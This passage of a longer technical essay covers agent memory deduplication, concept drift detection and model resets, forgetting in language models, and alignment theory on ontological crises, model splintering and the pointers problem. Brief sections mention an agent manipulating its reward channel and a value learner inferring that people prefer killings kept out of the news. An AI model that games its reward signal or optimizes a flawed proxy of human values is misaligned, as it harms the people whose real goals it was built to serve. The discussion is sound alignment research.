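An assistant built on a language model may keep notes between conversations, sometimes as a graph with a node for each person, place or project. An entity's description can then serve as its label. Suppose a user mentions in March that "Dr Costa" is allergic to nuts, and in May asks for a dinner menu for "my sister Ana", who is the same person. If the assistant has a separate entry for each description, it may look up Ana and miss the allergy. If it merges the entries for two different people called Ana, it may attribute one person's allergy to the other.

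*Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) reports the first problem in software that turns scientific papers into graphs. Language models don't always give the same entity the same identifier, which can create duplicate nodes. To avoid this, the software reuses the identifier of a close match if it finds one.

Memory systems for agents use similar rules. *H-Mem* (2026) first looks for a node with exactly the same name and a compatible type, then for similar names and aliases, and otherwise creates a new node. If "Aurora" was a project in March and has become a company by May, the types may no longer be compatible, in which case the exact match fails. The search for similar names may still find the old node, but it wouldn't connect "Ana" with "Dr Costa" unless one was already an alias of the other. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) also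 uses which other entities appear nearby and how close together in time the mentions are, which could help connect "Ana" with "Dr Costa" if both names often appear alongside the same relatives.

Loose matching causes wrong merges, and strict matching leaves duplicates. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) tests this trade-off with prompts that deliberately vary how they refer to the same entities, so it tests relabelling more directly than the video benchmarks do. The researchers used the test to choose how similar two descriptions must be before the software merges them. *MemFolder* (2026) tries to prevent the variation by giving the language model a list of standard names from earlier sessions to reuse. Consistent names matter because the entities named in a memory determine which other memories it may merge with.

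An agent also needs to distinguish a duplicate from a change. "Ana lives in Porto" and "Ana lives in Lisbon" may both be true at different times. *PlugMem* (2026) has a language model compare an earlier note with a later one, write a combined version and decide whether to deactivate the originals, which is a "soft" deletion. If the later note updates the same fact, the originals may no longer be needed. If the notes are only weakly related, the model's instructions include a warning that deactivating either one could harm later searches.

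H-Mem stores a timestamp and supporting evidence with each relation, so an agent can keep Porto as Ana's old address instead of treating it as a mistake. It also links each entity to the original text. If "Ana" turns out to be two people, the software can use that text to work out which facts belong to whom.

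## When the categories themselves are revised: concept drift and changing label sets

A spam filter accumulates a trained model and simple running estimates, such as how often it is wrong, but it doesn't track individual messages. The model and estimates can go out of date because people start to mean something else by "spam", or because somebody splits the label into "advertising" and "fraud". Whoever runs the filter then has to decide how much of the old learning to keep.

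### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answers

Let X be an input, such as the text of a message, and Y its right label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. Concept drift is a change in this distribution between two times, t and u:

Pₜ(X, Y) ≠ Pᵤ(X, Y).

Because P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), the joint distribution can change through either factor. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, use the usual names for these changes, virtual drift and real drift. In virtual drift, only the distribution of inputs changes, as when a spam filter receives more messages about holidays in December. In real drift, the correct label for the same input changes, as when a company decides that newsletters now count as spam.

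A change in the labeling rule and a change in the inputs alone call for different responses. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested this on artificial streams of 20,000 cases that changed halfway through. When the labeling rule changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% on one stream. When only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 new labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

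Most detectors can't distinguish the two kinds of drift. Some monitor the model's mistakes, which can become more common with either kind. Others monitor only the inputs, and the one Oda tested missed every change in the label rule. Oda's own monitor estimates both kinds of change and classified every drift correctly, with no false alarms in 40 runs, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. The monitor took 500 to 1,650 cases to respond.

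### How ADWIN detects a change

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", is a popular detector that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007. It keeps a window of recent numbers, such as a 1 for each case the model got wrong and a 0 for each case it got right. For each new case, it does the following:

1. It adds the new number to the window.
2. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, in many different places, and compares the averages of the two parts.
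3. If the averages differ by more than a bound ε for any split, it reports a change, drops the oldest numbers and checks again.

For an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁, the bound is

ε = √(½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n ÷ δ)),

where n = n₀ + n₁ and δ limits the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a model has been wrong 10% of the time over 1,000 cases, its error rate rises to 30%, and δ is 0.002. After 100 new cases the bound is 0.28, so a difference of 0.20 isn't enough. It falls to 0.20 after about 225 new cases, which is roughly when ADWIN would report the change. Practical versions often use a tighter bound and respond sooner.

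Software settings can add a further delay. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, point out that River, a software library for learning from data streams, runs ADWIN's test only once every 32 cases by default. This can delay an alarm by up to 31 cases.

ADWIN discards only the older part of its own window, but developers often use its alarm to trigger a reset of the whole model.

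### The price of a reset

Suppose an agent has estimated from 1,000 cases that about 10% of transactions are fraudulent. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0095. If a false alarm resets the estimate, then after 20 fresh cases the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.067, about seven times as large. There is a 12% chance that those 20 cases include no fraud. The agent needs another 1,000 cases to regain its old precision, much as a restarted track needs time to regain its velocity estimate.

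A reset can be a mistake even when the change is real. The table compares the typical (root-mean-square) error of two estimates made 20 cases after a possible change. One pools all 1,020 cases and the other uses only the 20 new ones.

| True rate after the change | Error if the agent keeps everything | Error if the agent resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no change) | 0.009 | 0.067 |
| 0.12 | 0.022 | 0.073 |
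| 0.30 | 0.196 | 0.102 |

The reset becomes the better choice only after about 380 new cases when the change is small (to 0.12), but it is already better after 20 when the change is large (to 0.30).

Gradual forgetting is a compromise. It uses the same kind of weighted average that can smooth an object's category. If each new case gets a weight of 1%, a case's influence halves with every 69 new cases. The standard error settles at about 0.021, the same as for an average of 199 cases. The estimate never becomes as precise as one from 1,000 stable cases, but a false alarm can't erase it.

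A trained model can also return partway to an earlier state. *RDumb++* (2026), a method for models that adapt while in use, includes a "soft reset" that replaces the current parameters θ with λθ₀ + (1 − λ)θ, where θ₀ is a saved starting point and λ is between 0 and 1. The paper describes this as keeping useful adaptation while undoing harmful drift. Even the method's full reset returns to a trained model, so it loses less than starting over with an untrained one.

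Other systems keep an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined by voting, and replace only the members that perform badly. Others store old models in case an earlier concept returns.

### Resetting compared with continued learning

Vaquet and Hinder tested resetting models on four kinds of artificial stream, with 500 streams of each kind. Each stream had 1,000 cases and one abrupt change in the label rule near the middle. The models learned from every case, and an alarm from one of three detectors reset them.

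Resets clearly helped when the change was severe, as on streams where the labels flipped. On streams with a mild change, models had higher error when they reset after the detector correctly caught the change than when they kept learning. This fits the arithmetic above, since a mild change leaves most of the old evidence useful.

False alarms generally went with higher error. Of 36 combinations of model, detector and stream type, 26 showed a significant positive correlation between the number of false alarms and the error, two showed a significant negative one and eight showed no significant correlation. High error may cause some of the false alarms, because a model's erratic mistakes can set off a detector that monitors mistakes. But repeated correct alarms also tended to go with higher error, probably because each one interrupts relearning. According to *A comprehensive analysis of concept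 drift locality in data streams* (2023), error-based detectors often raise many false alarms, which can mislead a classifier when a change affects only part of a stream.

On real data, keeping all past examples often works well. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) compared two random forests (ensembles of decision trees) on 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect measurements. They retrained both at regular intervals, one on all past data and the other only on the data since the last retraining. The forest trained on all the data was more accurate on eight of the 11 streams. On one of them its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 62.9% for the other forest, but on a stream of insect data with abrupt changes it was less accurate, at 63.2% compared with 69.8%.

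The comparison favours the forest that kept old data, because on most streams the other forest had only 50 cases to learn from. The timing of resets also mattered. On insect data that changed gradually, a simpler model scored 46.5% with no resets, 39.2% when reset every 60 cases and 52.6% when ADWIN triggered the resets. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that detecting drift is an ill-posed problem, because the apparent change depends on where one splits the data, and there is usually no way to check when the real change happened.

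Continued learning can also keep the people who monitor a model from noticing a change. Minato and colleagues studied an adaptive random forest of ten trees that learn from every case. The forest replaces a tree when that tree's ADWIN detector detects a change. After an abrupt change, ordinary learning in the existing trees removed 98.6% of the extra error, and replacing the first tree removed less than 1%.

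An outside monitor that waited for extra errors to accumulate therefore often counted too few to detect the change. At one setting, it missed 8% of changes that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50, because the forest adapted faster to the larger change. The forest's predictions were fine, but an operator who relied on the monitor wouldn't have known that the meaning of the labels had changed, and so wouldn't have corrected records or rules that still used the old meaning.

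### Concepts that return

Some changes reverse themselves. A spam campaign ends and starts again months later, or a weekday pattern returns after each weekend. An agent that recognizes the old concept can reuse what it learned. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) aims to enable this with a method that stores a description of each concept and compares new data with those descriptions.

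Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, tested how much such a memory helps. They used TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from a table of labelled examples without changing its parameters, so forgetting means removing rows from the table. On three artificial streams, they measured accuracy over the first 500 cases after an old concept returned. Accuracy was 17% to 51% with a table of the most recent 1,000 cases, because many of its rows followed a conflicting rule. It was 81% to 88% when they emptied the table at each change, and at least 99% when they restored the old concept's examples.

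How much the memory helps depends on how long relearning would take. If a concept lasts for J batches of data, the average gain in accuracy from restoring it is roughly

(1/J) × Σ max(0, a_stored − aⱼ),

where a_stored is the accuracy with the stored examples, aⱼ is the accuracy after relearning from j batches, and the sum runs from j = 1 to J − 1. For example, suppose a concept lasts for five batches, the stored examples give 90% accuracy, and relearning gives 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% after one to four batches. The gain is (30 + 20 + 10 + 5) ÷ 5 = 13 percentage points. If one batch were enough to relearn the concept, the gain would be almost zero.

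In experiments, Wu and colleagues' system, MICE, beat resetting by up to 8.5 points on concepts that were slow to learn, but by only 0.1 points on standard artificial streams, where the model could relearn each concept from about 200 cases. On 29 real streams, MICE averaged 83.8%, compared with 83.3% for keeping only the most recent 1,000 cases and 81.5% for resetting. On the worst stream for resetting, it scored 9.6 points lower than keeping the recent cases. Keeping the last 3,000 cases, which is simpler and takes less computation, beat a version of MICE on 21 of the 29 streams, although MICE averaged slightly higher because of large gains on a few streams with sharp changes.

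A stored memory is useful only if its examples come from a single concept. Wu and colleagues cut one set of streams into fixed segments. When the segments matched the true changes, stored examples beat resets by 3.1 points. When they moved the changes 200 cases into the segments, so that some memories mixed two concepts, stored examples did 3.7 points worse than resets. Forecasting has a similar problem when a track contains two people's positions.

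### When someone rewrites a definition

If a bank lowers its threshold for a suspicious transaction from 5,000 to 3,000 units, nobody needs a detector to discover the change. The bank also knows that only the old labels for transactions between the two thresholds might be wrong.

*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) describes a system that compares the old and new definitions, finds the records the difference could affect, and relabels only those. It sends ambiguous records to people, then updates the model, using some unaffected records to preserve what the model had already learned. On a benchmark built for the purpose, it reprocessed 14.7% of past records and took 179 seconds on average, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining. It found 94.6% of the affected records, and the rest kept labels that might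 be out of date.

The approach requires an explicit rule and the original records. A bank that stored only the labels "suspicious" and "not suspicious" couldn't apply a new threshold to old transactions.

### Splitting old categories

More often, developers want finer categories than they started with. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, studied what to do with data that has only the old, coarse labels. They point out that the developers of Mapillary, a driving dataset, relabelled their old images, while the developers of Argoverse, another driving dataset, labelled new data.

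In their largest test, a model first learned to sort 50,000 photographs of living things into 123 orders, such as the order that contains all beetles. It then had to distinguish 810 species. For this second task, the researchers could collect up to 50,000 species labels, for the old photographs or for new ones.

| Data and training for the species task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New photographs, training from scratch | 65.7% |
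| Old photographs relabelled, continuing from the old model | 71.3% |
| New photographs, continuing from the old model | 73.6% |
| Also using old photographs with their coarse labels | 83.0% |
| Also using the links between orders and species | 84.3% |
| All 100,000 photographs with species labels | 84.5% |

Labelling new photographs was slightly better than relabelling old ones, but its main advantage was leaving the old photographs as a second set with usable coarse labels. Training with these labels and the links between the categories came within 0.2 points of the result with twice as many species labels. Continuing from the old model also beat starting again by about eight points. But what the model had learned still had to change, since freezing the part that extracts features from images and training only the final classifier gave just 50.8%.

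A coarse label helps because it limits the possible fine labels. The model calculates the probability of an order by adding up those of its species:

P(order | image) = Σ P(species | image).

If someone has labelled an old photograph "beetle", training can push this sum toward one without anyone naming the species. The model can also guess the species and use the coarse label to correct the guess. Suppose it gives a photograph a 40% chance of being a certain moth, 35% of being one beetle species and 25% of being another. The label "beetle" rules out the moth, and rescaling the two remaining probabilities to total 100% gives 58% and 42%.

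These results assume that old and new data cost the same to label and that new data are easy to get. If the old data include rare events, such as near-collisions, relabelling them may be worth more. The method also works best when each new category lies wholly within an old one. Mapillary's revision increased the number of categories from 66 to 116 but also merged some objects from different categories. On that dataset, training with the category links scored 31.04, and training on the old labels without the links scored 31.05. Ignoring the old data scored lower, at 30.39, though each figure comes from a single run.

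### Label hierarchies that keep changing

Later work confirms that learning coarse categories before fine ones can help. *HyperFlow* (2026) tested this on a system that identifies what has changed between images. Refining the categories in steps worked better than training on the full detailed list at once, even when the all-at-once version started with information about how the categories were related.

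Learning is harder when the hierarchy grows in no particular order. *Online Continual Learning with Dynamic Label Hierarchies* (Wang, Twardowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wildlife records, in which a beginner may write "bird" and an expert the exact species. The models in the study received one label per image, at any level of detail, while new categories kept appearing. A new intermediate category could make two neighbouring categories count as only distantly related, which changed what the training rewarded.

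Standard methods for preventing forgetting didn't work well here, because models learned and forgot broad and fine categories at different rates. Freezing the feature extractor protected knowledge of fine categories but made models worse at recognizing broad ones, since a broad category such as "bird" has to keep adapting as new species arrive. Wang and colleagues' own method stores typical visual features for each category and keeps those of related categories similar. *CLEO* (2024), motivated by changing categories in autonomous driving, also found shortcomings in methods designed only to add new classes.

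*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes storing the version of the category list with every record and noting the parent of each new category, which prevents much of the damage to records and statistics. If "vehicle" splits into "car" and "truck", an analyst can still count the old "vehicle" records together with the new "car" and "truck" records. Goals that refer to the old category need more than a parent link, because the link doesn't determine whether cars and trucks deserve the same priority.

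### Forgetting in large models

A neural network stores what it has learned in shared parameters, so training it on new data can damage old knowledge even if nobody resets anything. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six small open language models on web pages collected after each model's original training data ended. Five of the six improved on questions about earlier news, on a score that weights all answer types equally. But the models also lost many correct answers, which the average scores don't show. On true-or-false questions about earlier events, between 8.5% and 13.1% of all answers went from right to wrong, depending on the model. For the best model, 26.0% went from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

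Some of these changes must be lucky guesses that later came out wrong. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing right is harder, the losses ranged from 1.6% to 11.7%. The new training data also included many pages that already existed when the models were first trained, so the models were partly retrained on old material. The result is encouraging for routine updates but weaker evidence about training on entirely new data.

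A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the knowledge. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on facts about two groups of invented people, then only on facts about new people whose answers resembled those of one group. Recall of the other group's facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on them, and then slowly declined.

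They explain this with a small model in which the internal codes for all facts share a common part of strength α, so learning a new fact also moves the internal states of old ones. If the new answers all pull in a similar direction, every old state moves the same way, at a rate of about α times the average pull. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model now favours the new kind of answer. Once it has learned the new facts individually, further training reverses most of this shift, but smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

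In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each update restored old facts. This resembles one reading of the Tempe log, in which the software still had the pedestrian's track but didn't use it in its forecast. A test at one moment can't distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge, so a developer who retrains a model after such a test may be replacing knowledge the model still has.

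The way a model learns also affects how much it forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own outputs, causes less forgetting than training on examples from elsewhere. It found that forgetting depends on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task move from the original ones, as measured by KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which would account for about a quarter of the variation. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that staying close to the old model on new data protects old skills only if the new data resemble the old. A more reliable guarantee requires keeping the old data and checking the model on them.

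### How far the comparison with a tracked object goes

As with a tracked object, much of the old evidence stays useful after a category is renamed. A photograph labelled "beetle" still helps a model learn beetle species.

When an agent tracks a pedestrian, her position two seconds ago remains a fact about her, and she can only have moved so far since. A stream of messages or photographs has no single object that persists through it, and the meaning of "spam" can change by any amount between two messages. Old cases may be a good guide to the new meaning or may all be misleading, so the agent has to test them against fresh labels.

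Whether a concept is "the same" as an earlier one is also partly a matter of choice. MICE adds new data to an old memory if predicting from that memory raises the error by at most two percentage points. Two concepts with different causes could pass this test. Merging them would do little harm to prediction, but a tracker that merged two pedestrians because they moved alike would lose one of them.

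## What happens to values when the categories they refer to change

Suppose a car's software assigns a value of −100 to hitting a person, −1 to hitting an obstacle and −0.2 to braking hard, which is uncomfortable and might cause a collision from behind. The car should brake whenever the expected loss from a collision is greater than 0.2, which means when the chance of a collision is above 0.2% for a person or 20% for an obstacle. If the estimated chance is 5% and the label changes from "person" to "obstacle", the car stops braking, even though its measurements of the person's position and speed are still accurate.

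Category probabilities can prevent this, though keeping her history doesn't. If the software still assigns a 10% chance that the object is a person, the expected value of a collision is 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (−1) = −10.9, and the car brakes for any chance above about 1.8%. Developers can also give unidentified objects the same protection as people, as Cruise did in the software that chose how to respond to a collision.

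The goal is still sound here, because "person" and "obstacle" mean what they meant before and a correct label would restore the right behaviour. It is harder to know what an agent should do when it replaces its categories but its goal still refers to the old ones.

### De Blanc's procedure for translating a goal

De Blanc calls this situation an ontological crisis. One way to avoid it is to define the goal in terms of what the agent senses, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximizing the numbers that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and the reward is only a stand-in that the agent might manipulate.

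He proposes translating the goal instead. His procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, holds the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models must have the same actions and observations.

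The agent looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. With good maps, each model can simulate the other. For example, the agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back and get roughly what the new model predicts.

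De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p ÷ q), which is zero when the approximation q equals the true distribution p. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The agent chooses the two maps that minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The sums cover every action, and the two terms with A compare the predicted observations. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each of those terms that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows his description in words.)

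The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U₀(old state).

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program searched for the maps from ten random starting points, and the best result gave the first three columns below. The last column uses the same map to translate a different goal, standing at old position 3.

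| New position | Old position it maps to | Value if the goal was position 4 | Value if the goal was position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But this goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the end. With the other goal, the agent would go to position 4, one step from the right end, though its designer might have meant "two steps from the left end", which is now position 3. The two models don't contain enough information to determine which the designer meant.

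De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true for the old states, which return to themselves at least 85% of the time, but not for the middle position of the new corridor, which does so only 28% of the time.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also doesn't cover agents whose sensors are replaced, models with different time steps or models with continuous quantities. In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it premature to look for an algorithm while so many of the philosophical problems were unsolved. Another asked why he used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions swap places. De Blanc specifies which distribution counts as the true one but doesn't explain why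 this measure is right for carrying over a goal.

### When the map ignores what mattered

De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the agent's values, so two things that look and behave alike will be treated alike even if one matters far more to the agent.

As an illustration, suppose the car's software replaces "person" and "obstacle" with "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "debris". The probabilities below are invented.

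| New category | Probability of mapping to "person" | Probability of mapping to "obstacle" | Transferred value of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.05 | −95.05 |
| Cyclist | 0.70 | 0.30 | −70.3 |
| Debris | 0.02 | 0.98 | −2.98 |

A cyclist is as easy to injure as a pedestrian, but hitting one now counts as about a quarter less bad. The 0.70 measures how much cyclists look and move like the things the software used to call "person", but the formula uses it as the probability that a person is present. The expected value of −70.3 would be correct if 0.70 were that probability, but the software may classify the object as a cyclist with certainty, and every cyclist is a person.

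The car would now brake for a cyclist at a collision risk of 0.28% instead of 0.2%. A tester could easily miss such a small change, but would probably notice a completely scrambled goal within minutes.

### The diamond maximizer

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) simplifies the problem by asking how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had practically unlimited computing power. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the puzzle avoids the difficulty of describing complicated human values.

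Suppose the agent's model contains atoms as basic objects, and its goal is to make diamonds, which it measures by counting carbon atoms with the right bonds. Then it discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic object called a carbon atom. A person would say that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and carry on making diamonds. Getting an agent to keep pursuing the same thing in the world after such a change is called ontology identification.

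The agent could look in its new model for a structure that fits the old description, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Either method could give more than one answer. Asking the programmers would help, but the agent would first have to find them in its new model, where they are also made of atoms.

Even a successful search leaves some decisions open. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Whether diamond made from it counts depends on what the designers wanted diamonds for, and they may never have thought about it. Similarly, if "person" has to be restated in terms of brain structures and mental abilities, any precise definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, and the facts about their brains don't settle which it should do.

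An agent might never have such a crisis if its goal and its prior (its initial probabilities for every hypothesis it can consider) use the same ontology, because it has no hypotheses outside that ontology to switch to. An agent that can imagine only worlds made of classical atoms would have to explain quantum experiments in those terms. It might conclude that it lives inside a huge computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. A goal about diamonds would still be well defined, but it would now refer to diamonds in the world that contains the computer.

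A change in an agent's categories doesn't always cause a crisis. De Blanc's agent has one only because it moves to a model in which its goal isn't defined. An agent that keeps its old categories avoids this crisis, but that doesn't make it safer. The designers wanted diamonds made of real carbon, and the agent might ignore real carbon altogether. A possible compromise is to give the agent a deliberately loose basic ontology and require each detailed hypothesis to include its own map back to it. The goal then applies under every hypothesis, but somebody still has to choose an ontology loose enough to fit the real world.

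### Rescuing a goal

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule for people: if something you value turns out to be made of parts, you should value those parts, arranged in that way, as you valued the whole. Its example is a species that values warmth for its own sake and discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this rule, the species would conclude that heat had always been this motion and go on preferring a warm summer to a cold winter, rather than despair that the universe contains no basic substance called heat.

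This rule handles the cyclist better than de Blanc's map does. A cyclist consists of a person and a bicycle, so hitting one should carry a penalty of at least 100, whatever a cyclist looks like from a distance. The agent needs to know what a cyclist consists of, which it can't learn from resemblance alone.

The rule is less helpful when an old category covered several different things. In an example from Arbital, people value the "heat" of both fireplaces and chili peppers. After learning that the two have different causes, they might keep valuing both or decide they had cared about only one.

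Some values also rest on a factual mistake. People who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric might have come to value the fluid itself. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could return to their original feeling about warmth and attach it to moving particles. This would make more sense than looking for the closest thing to caloric in modern physics, perhaps electricity. An agent can return to its original reason only if it recorded why it adopted the goal, and not if it stored only "maximize caloric".

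It isn't always clear how far back to go when rebuilding a value. Someone who believes in private property and then learns that property is made of atoms can keep her whole theory, or start again from her feelings about ownership and reward. Arbital leaves this choice open. It also acknowledges that consistency can't show that a goal should be rescued, because an agent that stopped caring about heat would be consistent too. The argument for rescuing a goal relies on what people want while they are still confused, and a programmer can't assume that an artificial agent shares that preference.

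### Model splintering

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when features or concepts shift as the world changes. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, has developed the idea at length. The paper argues that AI needs concept extrapolation, the ability to take a concept or goal defined in one context and extend it safely to a more general one.

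In a formal version, a refined model distinguishes more situations than the old one. Let q be the function that turns a new situation back into an old one by ignoring the added detail. A new reward function R* is a candidate translation of the old reward R if

R*(s) = R(q(s))

for every new situation s that corresponds to an old one. The goal has splintered if several natural candidates satisfy this but disagree about other situations the agent could meet.

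Suppose everyone in the car's training data was on foot, and the refined model can represent both walking and having a human body. "Avoid things that walk" and "avoid things with human bodies" both match the old goal perfectly in that data, but only the second covers cyclists. De Blanc's procedure would average out such differences, but an agent that checked for splintering would notice this one. It could then ask someone, or assume the worse outcome and value a collision at −100 until it had an answer.

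The agent can notice that two interpretations disagree without having a complete theory of human values, which is a practical advantage. But the check depends on what counts as a "natural" candidate. The rule "avoid things with human bodies, except this cyclist" also fits all the old data, and unless artificial rules like this are excluded, every goal splinters all the time. The formal version excludes them by requiring candidates to be simple, but it has no exact measure of simplicity.

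An agent can also go wrong without refining its model. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may call a white cat a dog, even though its categories and features haven't changed. A check that runs only when the model changes would miss this error.

Asking people won't always settle the matter either, because their own concepts can split, as "honour" has over the centuries. It is hard to say whether people kept their old values through such changes or later decided that whatever they had kept was what they had valued all along.

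### The pointers problem

Unlike de Blanc's agent, which translates its own goal, a value learner has to translate someone else's. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, points out that people mostly value things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. Statisticians call inferred quantities latent variables. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in an AI's model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model.

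Someone may, for example, want ghosts to be happy, and making her believe that they are wouldn't satisfy that wish. But if there are no ghosts, an AI trying to fulfill her wish with an accurate model of the world has nothing to make happy. If it adopts her model instead, it will make worse predictions. The same difficulty could affect values that most people share, if those values depend on a mistaken picture of the world.

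An AI can also learn the wrong values from watching what people do or asking them to rank outcomes. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if she sees news photographs of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that went unreported. The AI may learn that she prefers killings to stay out of the news.

An AI can understand an instruction without being motivated to follow its intended meaning, and it may use a familiar word for a slightly different concept. For example, its concept of a fusion generator might capture the most efficient designs and leave out the safety features that an engineer takes for granted. So people may not be able to just tell a capable AI what they want in English, even if it knows what they mean by "happiness" or "tree". Current language models do make that approach more plausible than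 it was in 2020.

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) argues that an approximation of someone's values is almost never good enough to optimize, because a powerful optimizer will find the cases where the approximation is wrong. A self-driving car that undervalues cyclists by 30% might brake slightly late. A system that planned a city's roads with the same values might systematically move risk from pedestrians to cyclists, because it would count that as an improvement.

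The correct translation may also differ from person to person. People regularly lose beliefs that their values depended on, and they have opinions about how to adjust their values. Someone who stops believing in ghosts might decide that she had really cared about respecting the dead. On this view, her preference about how to handle the change is itself one of her values, and an AI should learn it.

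### When a concept is guaranteed to survive

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a translation between two models must exist. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each latent variable must account for everything the two observations have in common. Writing Λ for the variable, this condition, called mediation, is

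P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's variable could calculate hers, whichever variable Bob uses. She has that guarantee exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is the standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, you can find the temperature by measuring any reasonably large region, and once you know the temperature, the details of one region give almost no information about a distant one.

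Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between the observations, so it must contain any information that appears in both. It is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his explanatory variable, and Alice's variable must be calculable from whichever he uses.

The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails was more common, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the recorded answer. Someone who doesn't know the bias has about one bit, as much as for a fair coin toss.

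The category "person" doesn't satisfy mediation for two photographs of a cyclist, because knowing that she is a person doesn't explain why both show the same red jacket. But the guarantee for Alice requires only that her category satisfy redundancy, as long as Bob's variable satisfies mediation. If each photograph is enough to show that there is a person in it, then any complete explanation of what the photographs share must include that fact. Bob's model therefore contains the information even if he has no word for "person".

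The theorem is more reassuring than de Blanc's procedure, but it applies to fewer cases. It requires both models to make the same predictions about the chosen observations, and an agent often changes its ontology because the old one predicted badly. In the corridor, the old model predicts that it takes three steps to get from the left end to the right, and the new model predicts four, so the theorem doesn't apply to those observations. It could still cover concepts from an old theory in situations where that theory worked, such as Newtonian gravity at everyday speeds.

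Wentworth and Lorell also note that natural latents don't always exist. The happiness of ghosts fails the redundancy test, because no observation reveals it. So does anything that matters but leaves no clear trace, such as whether a smiling person is in pain. Even if Bob's model is guaranteed to contain a concept, that doesn't provide a way to find it or to determine how much Bob should care about it.

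### Ontology shifts as one kind of generalization

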